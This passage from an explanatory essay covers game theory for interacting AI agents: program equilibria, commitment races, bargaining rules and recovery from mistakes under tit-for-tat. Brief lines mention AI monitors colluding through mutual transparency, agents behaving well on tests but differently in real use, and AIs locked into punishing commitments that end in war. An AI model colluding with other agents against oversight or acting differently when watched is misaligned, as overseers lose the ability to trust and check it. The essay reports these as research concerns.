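Programs built on these different principles mostly cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the strict program and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program cooperates whenever the strict one does, and the strict one cooperates if it can prove that the simulating one will. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, so Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. Two other proof-based designs also cooperate with both of these and with each other. The exception is the copy-checker,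 which defects against all four. They defect in return, except that the simulating program has a small chance of cooperating outright.

One of those four designs, PrudentBot, can still clash with a simulating program. PrudentBot is designed not to cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and that the other program would defect against a constant defector with at least a certain probability. Suppose that threshold is 99%. A simulating program with a 5% chance of cooperating outright defects against a constant defector only 95% of the time, so it fails the test. PrudentBot then defects, and the simulating program nearly always copies it. With a threshold of 90%, both would have cooperated.

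### Many equilibria, and programs that want different ones

Programs can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. An outcome is a program equilibrium if the players can reach it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. A player's guaranteed minimum is the payoff it gets by making its best reply when the others do all they can to hold that payoff down.

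The proof extends the copy-checker. Everyone submits the same program, which specifies each player's part and punishment. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others play the moves that hold that player to its minimum payoff, so nobody gains by deviating alone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Oesterheld gave Filan an example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first accepts this because if it submitted any other program, the second would defect and the first would get at most 1.

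If each owner submits the version that favours itself, each program is a best choice in some equilibrium, but not the same one. The texts don't match, so both programs punish and each owner gets 1, though either would rather have accepted 1.8. Replacing the text comparison with a proof or a simulation wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the owners disagree about the terms. The strict and simulating programs probably work so well together because they are all designed to reach the same outcome, full cooperation.

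In Chicken the same mismatch does more harm. A driver can guarantee itself at least 1 by swerving, and the other can hold it to 1 by driving straight, so driving straight is the punishment. Suppose each owner submits a program written for the outcome in which its own driver goes straight and the other swerves. Neither program's text matches the one the other checks for, so both punish by driving straight. They crash and get 0 each, less than the 1 that either could have got by swerving. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers one player departing from an agreed set of programs, and these owners never agreed on a set.

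### When people tried it

Early open tournaments suggested that it is hard for programs to use each other's code. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong submitted programs to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could read its opponent's source code. According to Glass, analysing the code worked so poorly that the top three programs did not use it and chose their moves at random. A second tournament, in 2014, gave entrants a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents.

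Oesterheld told Filan that, as he remembered it, programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. In a later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, many entrants' programs cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Such checks are easy to fool, but Filan, who took part, said they were better than nothing for people who couldn't write anything cleverer in the short space allowed. He realised afterwards that, since each entrant could submit three programs, an entrant might have done better by having two of them cooperate only with the third.

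The tournaments show that access to a program's code doesn't guarantee knowing what the program will do. But small contests among hobbyists can't show what well-funded developers would achieve, and the 2013 entrants lacked most of the methods described above. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have since used language models to read and write such programs, which makes the programs' exact wording matter less.

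### Knowing only part of the code

Agents will usually know something about each other without having the full code. One company might query another's agent, or know which model it was built on. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each opponent it might be facing. The program cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. They call the required probability "caution". They measure "transparency" from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes.

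Eight programs, including the strict one, the lenient one and the one that always defects, played a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. The analysis covered both equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. At a caution of 0.8, with information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

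The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and the results of some matches rest on an unproved assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. If real agents behave similarly, a small loss of information, such as an update that makes one agent harder to predict, could end cooperation abruptly.

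With full transparency, every simulated population of these eight programs ended up cooperating, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. The strict program was the only one present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a share of at least one ninth. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that conditional commitments can prevent conflict. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI agents meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

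They also proved a limit that holds whatever programs the players choose. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, reading adds nothing. Players who don't randomize over programs can then sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent that behaves well on every test but differently in real use would put its partners in this position.

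### Accidents and escalation

In all these models, each program makes one move, which takes effect exactly as the program chose it. The strict program can prove that its neighbour will output "share the disk", but a log file could still fill the disk an hour later. The models don't include such events, so they can't show how either program would respond.

Randomness that a designer has written into the code is the closest this work comes to an accident. Critch and colleagues describe a version of the strict program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* = 0.95. A small, known failure rate therefore doesn't destroy cooperation. But both programs can read that failure rate in the code, which they couldn't do for a fault nobody foresaw.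 The game also ends before either can retaliate for a failure.

The models also provide little guidance on how severe a response should be. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how much to punish a program that defects 5% more than it should, and that papers on program equilibrium mostly treat the question informally. The basic Prisoner's Dilemma allows only one size of punishment. Critch and colleagues propose a larger game with a third move, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Two encroachers get 0 each, compared with 1 each for mutual defection and 2 each for mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build a program that aims first for cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only as a last resort. Even that program would choose its severity once, before anything had happened, whereas in escalation, agents respond to harm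 already done and to each other's responses.

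## Can agents commit to incompatible demands before they learn of each other's?

Two agents can each commit to a demand before either knows the other's, and the demands may then add up to more than there is to share. This can happen whenever there is a delay between one side committing and the other side seeing the commitment. Programs that read each other's code can adapt to it, but their owners still have to choose the programs first. An owner who expects the other side to adapt has a reason to choose early and demand a lot.

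### The argument for a race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents may rush into commitments even when all of them would do better to wait. The argument has six steps:

1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care how their present options came about, even if someone created them by bullying.
2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when giving in costs less than resisting.
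3. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in without retaliating.
4. It therefore gains by committing first, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time to adapt.
5. Each agent then wants to commit early, before it has learned and thought as much as it otherwise would.
6. Agents that commit early may do so in ignorance of each other, and it may be impossible to honour both commitments.

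Whether an agent commits "first" depends here on what it knows rather than when it acts. An agent that commits on Tuesday without having heard of another agent's commitment on Monday is as free to make demands as if it had moved first. Knowledge can therefore hurt an agent as well as help it. An agent able to predict that a stubborn counterpart will insist on 60% has a reason to settle for 40%, while the counterpart gets more by having predicted nothing.

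Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not see the danger in time to choose better commitments, because they have to choose before they are as wise as they will later become. The situation resembles the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose whether to pass or take the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take just before the other does.

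Kokotajlo described these as strong claims "weakly held", and did not argue that disastrous commitments were the most likely outcome. Step 2 also doesn't hold for agents that would rather walk away than reward a bully, and the more such agents there are, the less anyone gains by racing to commit.

### When both sides punish unfairness

Agents can clash even if neither wants to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory, and each commits to heavily punishing anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

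Both solutions are rules for choosing a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal.

Suppose agents A and B are dividing 90 hours of processor time, and neither gets any if they disagree. A could use all 90 hours, but B has work for only 45. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their hours, so each gets 45 (45 × 45 is 2,025, while 60 × 30 is 1,800). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of what it could use, in this case two thirds, so A gets 60 hours and B gets 30.

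If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they ask for 60 and 45 hours, a total of 105 when only 90 are available. Each sees the other asking for 15 hours too many, so both triggers fire. If they swapped rules, A would ask for 45 and B for 30, leaving 15 hours unclaimed. An agent that binds itself years in advance may not know which rule will favour it, so whether the two fight depends partly on luck.

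More study might not bring the agents to the same rule, because different models of bargaining support different ones. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two sides that make repeated demands and face a penalty for backing down that rises with the amount they concede. As that penalty becomes very high, the model selects a third rule, Kalai's proportional solution, which divides the gains in a fixed ratio. Dutta notes that models in which the sides take turns making offers support the Nash solution instead. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* also supports the Nash solution when commitments are very weak, though in a generalised form that can favour one side.

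Dutta's model also gives a reason for optimism, because bargainers who know each other well agree immediately in it, even when the penalty for backing down is very large. Dutta represents this familiarity by ruling out any plan that both bargainers would want to renegotiate. The result may not apply to two agents that bound themselves before they met, since they have had no chance to get to know each other.

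### Two demands for 60

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out about the other's demand.

Suppose the agents are dividing 100 and split it evenly if neither commits. If one commits to 60, the other takes the remaining 40. If both commit to 60, both get nothing.

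| | Other doesn't commit | Other commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't commit** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Commit to 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, so it has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. If each commits with probability *p*, committing and not committing must be worth the same:

60(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*

This gives *p* = 0.2. Both agents commit, and so clash, 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Each agent gets 48 on average, 2 less than if neither could commit.

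Clashes become rarer when they do more damage. If each agent loses 100 in a clash instead of getting nothing, *p* falls to 1/15 and the chance of a clash falls to about 0.4%. The agents also do slightly better on average, as the last column of the table shows.

| What each gets in a clash | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/3 | 11.1% | 46.7 |
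| 0 | 1/5 | 4% | 48 |
| −100 | 1/15 | 0.4% | 49.3 |

Bigger demands, by contrast, make the agents commit more often. If they can lock in 90 instead of 60, and a clash again leaves both with nothing, each commits 80% of the time. They then clash in 64% of games and average only 18 each.

All these figures depend on each agent correctly judging how often the other commits. In the example with demands of 60, if each agent believes the other commits only 10% of the time, committing seems worth 54 and not committing 49, so both commit and clash every time. Agents that have never met and have no record of similar encounters could easily make an error of this size.

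### How delay creates the race

In the table, the agents choose simultaneously whether to commit, but agents can also choose when to commit. Suppose each picks a random moment within a period of length 1, and its commitment becomes visible 0.1 later. An agent that sees the other's commitment before making its own takes the 40. If their moments are less than 0.1 apart, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, both commit before seeing the other's commitment. Each agent gets 40.5 on average.

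If one agent commits at the very start while the other still picks a random moment, they clash only if the other commits within the first 0.1. The early agent therefore gets 60 nine times in ten, or 54 on average. The other agent can make the same calculation, but if both commit at the start, they clash every time and get nothing.

An agent that expects the other to commit at the start does better by waiting, which would give it 40. So the agents can avoid a clash if they can predict which of them will wait. When the timing is random, shortening the delay also helps. With a delay of 0.01, both commit before learning of the other's commitment only about 2% of the time. A shorter delay doesn't help if they commit at exactly the same moment.

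### Why rational bargainers reach an impasse

Economists studied incompatible commitments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's account of such commitments. In the model, two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns what it would cost to back down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole prize is worth, and in the second case the side is stuck with its demand. Crawford found that when sides are unlikely to get stuck, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

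Conflict is unavoidable here even when commitments probably won't hold. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, proved a similar result for a version in which both sides' costs become public, where the reason is easier to see. Let *q* be the chance that a side gets stuck with its demand. Suppose the two sides would split 100 evenly, but one demands nearly everything instead. If it is free to back down, it can still accept 50. If it is stuck, it gets nearly 100 when the other side is free and nothing when the other is stuck too, an average of about 100(1 − *q*). That is more than 50 whenever *q* is below one half, so an even split can't last. The side with the smaller share of an uneven split has even more reason to demand nearly everything.

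Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, model two sides that can each attempt a commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate any strategy that does worse than another whatever the opponent does. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain: one side gets everything, the other does, or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts bind only with probability *q*, a single outcome remains, in which both sides demand everything and reach an impasse with probability *q*².

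A slightly unreliable device can therefore be worse than a perfect one. Suppose attempts to commit bind 90% of the time, and the sides split 100 evenly if neither is bound. Against an opponent that always tries to claim everything, a side that never attempts gets 5 on average, because the opponent's attempt fails one time in ten. A side that also attempts gets 9.5, minus the small cost of attempting, because sometimes only its own attempt binds. So both attempt, and 81% of negotiations end with nothing for anyone. If attempts always bind, a second attempt gains nothing and still costs money, so one side can do no better than give way. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, that the only alternative to costly conflict was for one side to have strong authority over the other.

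These results depend on the assumption that the chance of being bound is unrelated to the size of the demand. Dutta's 2011 paper also considers costs of backing down that can range from zero to more than the whole prize, and that both sides observe almost exactly. A side facing a bigger demand has less to gain by conceding, so it is more likely to stick to its own. This discourages large demands, and impasse often disappears. It never occurs if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are separate and high ones are common enough.

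For AI agents, this suggests that the kind of device matters. A deposit that an agent loses if it backs down resembles the cost in Dutta's model. A rule locked in code, which holds or fails for reasons unrelated to how much the agent demanded, is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

When more than two parties bargain, the effect of early commitments depends largely on whether a deal needs everyone's consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models parties that can each declare in advance that they will reject anything below some threshold. If the decision has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains from a deal. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can leave out a party that demands too much.

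People do better than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12. In the basic game, one person proposed a division and the other could reject it. Rejection left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In a second version, responders could first bind themselves to reject anything below a chosen amount. Most demanded about half or slightly more, although a purely self-interested responder should have demanded €10. When both people could commit at the same time, both tended to commit to half. In later rounds, nearly every pair reached a deal in both versions with commitment, while rejections remained common in the basic game.

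This is good evidence that the power to commit can reduce conflict, even when neither side can see the other's choice in advance. But everyone knew the prize was €12, and half of it was an obvious demand. Agents A and B had no equally obvious way to divide their 90 hours, because two reasonable standards gave different answers.

### Do capable agents have to hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), challenges step 5 of Kokotajlo's argument. It argues that an agent loses its advantage only when it learns what the other has committed to, so the agent can think for as long as it likes and make its own commitment before reading the other's. Simple agents with fixed ultimatums win in thought experiments because everyone already knows about the ultimatum. A real agent would struggle to make its ultimatum known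 to rivals that have chosen not to read it.

This argument fits the case in the post, in which distant superintelligences learn about each other by running simulations. It fits a shared server less well, because the last free disk space goes to whichever agent claims it first, and an agent that stops to think may lose it. Refusing to look also doesn't rule out a clash, since two agents that decide slowly and without seeing each other's choices can still both demand 60.

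The post therefore adds a rule to make such clashes less destructive. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the share each finally keeps, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*)

so *x* = 47. Their demands exceeded the pie by 2 points, and they lose 6 points between them instead of all 100. The extra half-point is there to deter greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% in case the other wanted only 30%, and would still keep 49% if it guessed wrong.

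The half-point is also a response gain of 0.5, so the retaliation settles down. A milder punishment reduces the damage from a mistake, but it also makes a rigid demand less risky. Under the post's rule, two agents that both demand 60 keep 20 each. The first row of the earlier table shows that agents that expect to keep 20 in a clash commit more often, and do worse on average, than if a clash left them with nothing.

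Within days, the post's author had added two doubts. First, an agent might not be able to avoid imagining its rival accurately while deciding what to do. Second, an agent might add an exception to its commitment: "I will yield to anyone who fixed an ultimatum without knowing that I would yield." It might do so because the exception avoids some clashes and can't encourage rivals who don't know about it. But then a rival that blindly fixes an ultimatum wins again, and the race may return. The author then settled for a narrower claim, that proportionate punishment can stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

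### Reputation and the willingness to refuse

Reputation discourages many threats among people, and it may do the same among agents that meet repeatedly. In the 60–40 example, an agent that refuses 40 loses 40 once. Each later demand it accepts leaves it with 10 less than an even split would. The agent therefore gains by refusing if that prevents more than four later demands.

Kokotajlo accepts that reputation outweighs the gains from bullying in most everyday cases, but gives several reasons it might not restrain advanced AI. An AI could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, which people can't do. It might be hard to retaliate against, or able to make a threat so severe that later encounters hardly matter. It might also expect to meet few others who would exploit a concession. These are conjectures about future systems, and they apply less to commercial agents that deal with the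 same customers every day.

Reputation can also make agents more stubborn. Dutta describes economic models in which some bargainers never lower their demands and rational bargainers imitate them to get a larger share, which can delay agreement for a long time. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), records of offers on sites such as eBay show significant delay and disagreement, but also frequent offers to split the difference.

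Agents that refuse unfair offers could remove the incentive to race to commit first. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and some agents would accept 40 while the rest would walk away. Committing to 60 beats an even split only if more than five in six agents would accept, so it would be enough for a sixth of agents to refuse, as long as the others knew about it. But refusal can't deter an agent that has already committed, and in that case both sides just lose the deal.

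A commenter on the 2025 post replies that refusal punishes an agent for its earlier decision to become unyielding, even if the agent can no longer change its mind. If agents refuse ultimatums as a rule, fewer agents will choose to issue them. This works only on agents that can foresee the refusal and adjust to it.

### Would a flexible commitment be safer?

A wise agent might commit to a procedure instead of a fixed demand, such as "I demand 60 unless I verify that you have locked in an incompatible demand". The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. A rival that knows the agent will back down can lock in 60 unconditionally and leave the agent with 40. Each side then has a reason to remove the exception, and choosing between a flexible and a rigid commitment becomes another game of Chicken.

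Ellingsen (1995), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, found a similar tension in a model where successful strategies spread. When the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours bargainers who accept half or more and reject anything less, so everyone splits evenly. When the size is uncertain, more flexible strategies tend to appear, but their flexibility helps greedy strategies spread.

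An agent could be flexible without rewarding greed by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If it accepts 40 of 100 80% of the time, a rival that demands 60 gets 48 on average, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. Like Schelling's threat to punish only sometimes, this deters with less harm than certain punishment. It also helps when the two sides disagree about what is fair. If agent A demands 60 of the 90 processor hours and agent B thinks 45 is fair, B can accept 70% of the time. A then averages 42 hours, so it gains nothing by demanding more than B thinks fair, and they fail to agree in 30% of cases instead of always. The method still loses those deals, and it deters only a rival that knows the acceptance rate.

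Commitments that expire don't remove the problem either. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments lapse at random, while any uncommitted side could make a new one. This led to a war of attrition, in which each side held out hoping the other would have to give way first. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead favours safe Pareto improvements, which would leave each side's demands unchanged and reduce the harm when they clash.

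### Does updateless decision-making solve the problem?

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial beliefs, then follows it whatever it later learns. Such an agent can hold firm without a separate commitment device. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and one discovers that its rival has locked in a demand for 60. An ordinary agent would take the remaining 40, but an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned of the demand. If the rival could have predicted its response, that policy may be to refuse, because a rival that expects refusal gets nothing by demanding 60. Two updateless agents could both predict this and split the 100 evenly.

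Agents can commit to incompatible demands before they learn of each other's if they start with certain beliefs about each other. Suppose an updateless agent is splitting 100 with another agent, and initially believes that nine in ten others will accept 40 and the rest will insist on half. It expects to get 54 on average by demanding 60, and only 50 from an even split, so its policy is to demand 60. If two agents start with this belief, both demand 60 and both get nothing. Either could avoid the clash by reacting to what it sees of the other, but their policies rule this out. Neither agent had to hurry, and the conflict results from a mistaken starting belief instead of a delay.

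The timing problem can also return when an agent becomes updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making many commitments at once. A real agent can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it fixes its policy. If it thinks too briefly, it may fix a foolish policy, but if it thinks for longer, it may learn of a rival's demand and give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk also treats the decision to become updateless as a commitment. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution hadn't been binding.

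## Why can tit-for-tat turn one mistake into a lasting feud?

Tit-for-tat can turn one mistake into a lasting feud because it responds to retaliation the same way as to an unprovoked attack. An agent following the rule cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. If two such agents meet and one defects by accident, each later defection copies an earlier one, and neither agent has a reason to stop. The feud doesn't get more severe unless at least one side returns more harm than it received.

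Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which submitted programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the 63 surviving programs from the second contest and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Another 31% went to a more elaborate version with extra rules for escaping alternating retaliation. Those rules probably seldom applied, because moves in the tournament always took effect as the programs chose them. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several less famous entries did well when moves could go wrong.

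### One mistaken defection

Suppose two agents on the shared server decide each hour whether to keep to their share of the disk (cooperate) or take more (defect). The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both agents play tit-for-tat. In round 3, a bug makes agent A take more than its share.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
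| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

The agents keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the agent whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the other agent defects by mistake, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake.

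The feud is worse if the agents take turns instead of moving at the same time. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, notes that one error between two tit-for-tat players then leads to unbroken mutual defection. Each player copies the move just before its own, so after the first defection neither has a cooperative move to copy. Each averages 1 point per round, compared with 2.5 when they move simultaneously. Agents that watch their logs and respond to what they find are probably closer to taking turns than to moving simultaneously.

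### Why rare mistakes are enough

In the long run, it makes no difference how rare the mistakes are. Suppose each move comes out wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Agent A's move in round 100 copies B's move in round 99, which copied A's move in round 98, and so on back to the start. Each mistake along this chain reverses the result, so A cooperates if the chain contains an even number of mistakes. After *t* rounds, the probability of that is

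½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)^*t*

which approaches one half for any error rate between 0 and 1. B's move in round 100 comes from a separate chain with its own mistakes, so the two moves are independent. All four outcomes therefore become equally likely. The agents cooperate half the time, and each gets (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 on average.

A lower error rate only delays the decline in cooperation. With errors in 1% of moves, cooperation falls to about 75% after 35 rounds and 57% after 100. With errors in 0.1% of moves, the fall to 75% takes about 350 rounds, which two software agents could play in minutes. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, also concluded that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates.

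Grim trigger, a harsher rule, does even worse. It cooperates until the other side first defects, then defects forever. If each agent errs in 1% of rounds, two agents using this rule cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake, and almost never afterwards.

### Forgiving some defections

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat agent always tries to cooperate after cooperation, but it also forgives some defections at random. Suppose it forgives one in three and 1% of its moves go wrong. After the other side cooperates, it cooperates with probability 0.99. After a defection, it cooperates with probability

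(1/3 × 0.99) + (2/3 × 0.01) = 0.337.

If both agents use this rule and each cooperates a fraction *x* of the time, then

*x* = 0.99*x* + 0.337(1 − *x*)

so *x* = 0.337/0.347, or about 97%. Each mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents forgives.

With these payoffs, one in three is also the highest rate at which an agent can forgive defections without rewarding them. A player that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then goes back to cooperating and the other side retaliates, it gets 0 instead of 3. When the other side forgives with probability *f*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *f*), which equals the gain when *f* is one third. If an agent forgives half of all defections, an exploiter can defect every other round and average 3.25, compared with 3 for cooperating. The limit is lower in short relationships, falling to about one defection in four if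 there is a 10% chance after each round that the two never meet again.

Even an agent that forgives only one defection in three does worse than strict tit-for-tat against an opponent that always defects. The forgiving agent averages 0.67 points per round instead of 1, while the defector averages 2.33 instead of 1.

### Accepting a deserved retaliation

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault instead of forgiving at random. An agent that defects without justification loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. Retaliating against an agent in bad standing is justified, so the retaliator keeps its own good standing. If agent A defects by mistake, agent B retaliates once. A accepts the retaliation and cooperates, which ends the dispute.

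Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to mistakes. When they have, contrition restores cooperation even faster and without the risk of exploitation. The difference arises because a contrite agent can end only the feuds it started, while a generous agent will eventually end a feud whoever started it. If a plain tit-for-tat agent defects against a contrite agent by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and they start to alternate defections.

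Contrition also depends on both sides agreeing about what happened. If A cooperates but B's log wrongly records a defection, B retaliates, believing this is justified. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it treats the retaliation as a new offence, and the two take turns defecting, just as plain tit-for-tat players would. An exploiter can also defect once without retaliation if it convinces a contrite agent that the agent itself broke the rules.

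The full disk on the shared server is an even harder case, because neither agent did anything wrong and each blames the other. Two contrite agents would defect indefinitely, because each would believe itself innocent. Two generous agents would each retaliate about twice before cooperating again.

### Repeating what worked

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If agent A defects by mistake, it scores 5 and defects again, while B scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and switch back to cooperation. The rule also recovers from the full disk, where each agent believes that the other exploited it. Both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

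In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in simulations where successful strategies spread and new ones appeared by mutation. But Wu and Axelrod concluded that it isn't robust. It is easy to exploit, because it cooperates every other round against a constant defector. The defector averages 3 points per round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, while win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5.

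It can also exploit an agent that always cooperates. If it defects against such an agent by mistake, it gets 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs, so the accident causes lasting harm even though nobody retaliates.

The table compares pairs of agents that use the same rule and correctly observe each other's moves. The last column ignores errors.

| Rule | Cooperation with 1% errors | Average payoff with 1% errors | What a constant defector averages against it |
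|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous, forgiving one in three | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite | 98% | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | 3 |

These results also depend on the agents moving simultaneously. Neill found that when players take turns, one error traps two win-stay, lose-shift players in a repeating six-move cycle that includes defections by both. Firm But Fair, a rule that defects only after the other side has exploited it, recovers from an error when players take turns, but when they move simultaneously it leaves them alternating defections forever. Neill also found rules with longer memories that recover in the turn-taking game and still resist constant defectors. A designer therefore needs to know how the agents' moves will be timed before choosing a rule to recover from errors.

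### Waiting for enough evidence

An agent can also delay punishment until it has enough evidence that the other side broke the agreement. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study agreements in which players choose their moves at random with agreed probabilities, so a single move can't show whether a player is cheating. Their players run a statistical test on the record of moves and punish only if the other side fails it. Capitaine and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes this way, if they disregard extremely improbable runs of bad luck.

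Suppose two agents agree that each will use the spare disk space on a random half of nights. If one agent punishes the other only for using it on 65 or more nights out of 100, an honest agent has about a 0.2% chance of being wrongly punished. But an agent that uses the space on 60% of nights has only about an 18% chance of being punished, so a patient exploiter can take a little more than its share for a long time. Collecting more nights of evidence would catch the exploiter more reliably but would also delay the response to a serious attack.

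### When retaliation grows

The basic Prisoner's Dilemma allows only one size of retaliation, so a mistake can cause a long feud but not an increasingly severe one. Real agents can often choose how much harm to do, so whether a dispute grows depends on their response gains (the harm each agent returns divided by the harm it perceives).

If two agents each return 110% of the harm they perceive, the 20th retaliation does 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much harm as the original incident. If each returns 90%, the 20th does about an eighth as much harm as the original. Even then, the total harm by the time the exchange dies out is ten times that of the original incident. At 50%, the total is only twice the original.

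When two agents have different gains, the dispute grows if the product of the gains is above one. Gains of 1.3 and 0.8 have a product of 1.04, so the harm rises by 4% each time both agents have responded. If the second agent lowers its gain to 0.7, the product falls to 0.91 and the dispute shrinks. One agent can therefore stop the growth on its own, but only by returning much less harm than it receives.

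Retaliation can also escalate when agents misjudge harm. If two agents try to retaliate exactly in kind but each overestimates the harm it has suffered by 10%, the harm grows just as it would if they deliberately returned 110%, even though both believe they are being proportionate.

### Richardson's arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, found the same condition in a model of arms races that he developed between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of arms that two states hold, the model is

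d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* are standing grievances. If *kl* is less than *ab*, the arms race settles at a stable level. If *kl* is greater and both states have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

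Without grievances, the first state would settle on *k*/*a* units of arms for every unit the other holds, and the second on *l*/*b*. These ratios, each a state's reaction divided by its restraint, correspond to the response gains in an exchange of retaliation. If their product is above one, the arms race escalates without limit.

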